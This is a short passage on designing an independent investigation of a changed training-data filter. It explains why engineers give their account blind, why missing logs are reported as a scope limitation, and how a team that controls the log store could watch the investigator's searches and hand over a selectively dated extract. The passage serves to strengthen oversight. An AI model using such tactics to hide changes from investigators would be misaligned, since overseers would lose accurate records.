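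The investigator can see from the logs when the setting changed but not why, so the engineers still need to explain it. The engineers first write their own account of the filter, without seeing the investigator's queries or results, and then answer questions. If the company had already deleted the February logs, the report should list the missing logs as a scope limitation.

If the training team ran the log store, it could see the investigator search for the filter's name on Monday morning. By that afternoon it could prepare an explanation, or offer an extract that begins in May, and the investigator might never learn about the change in April.
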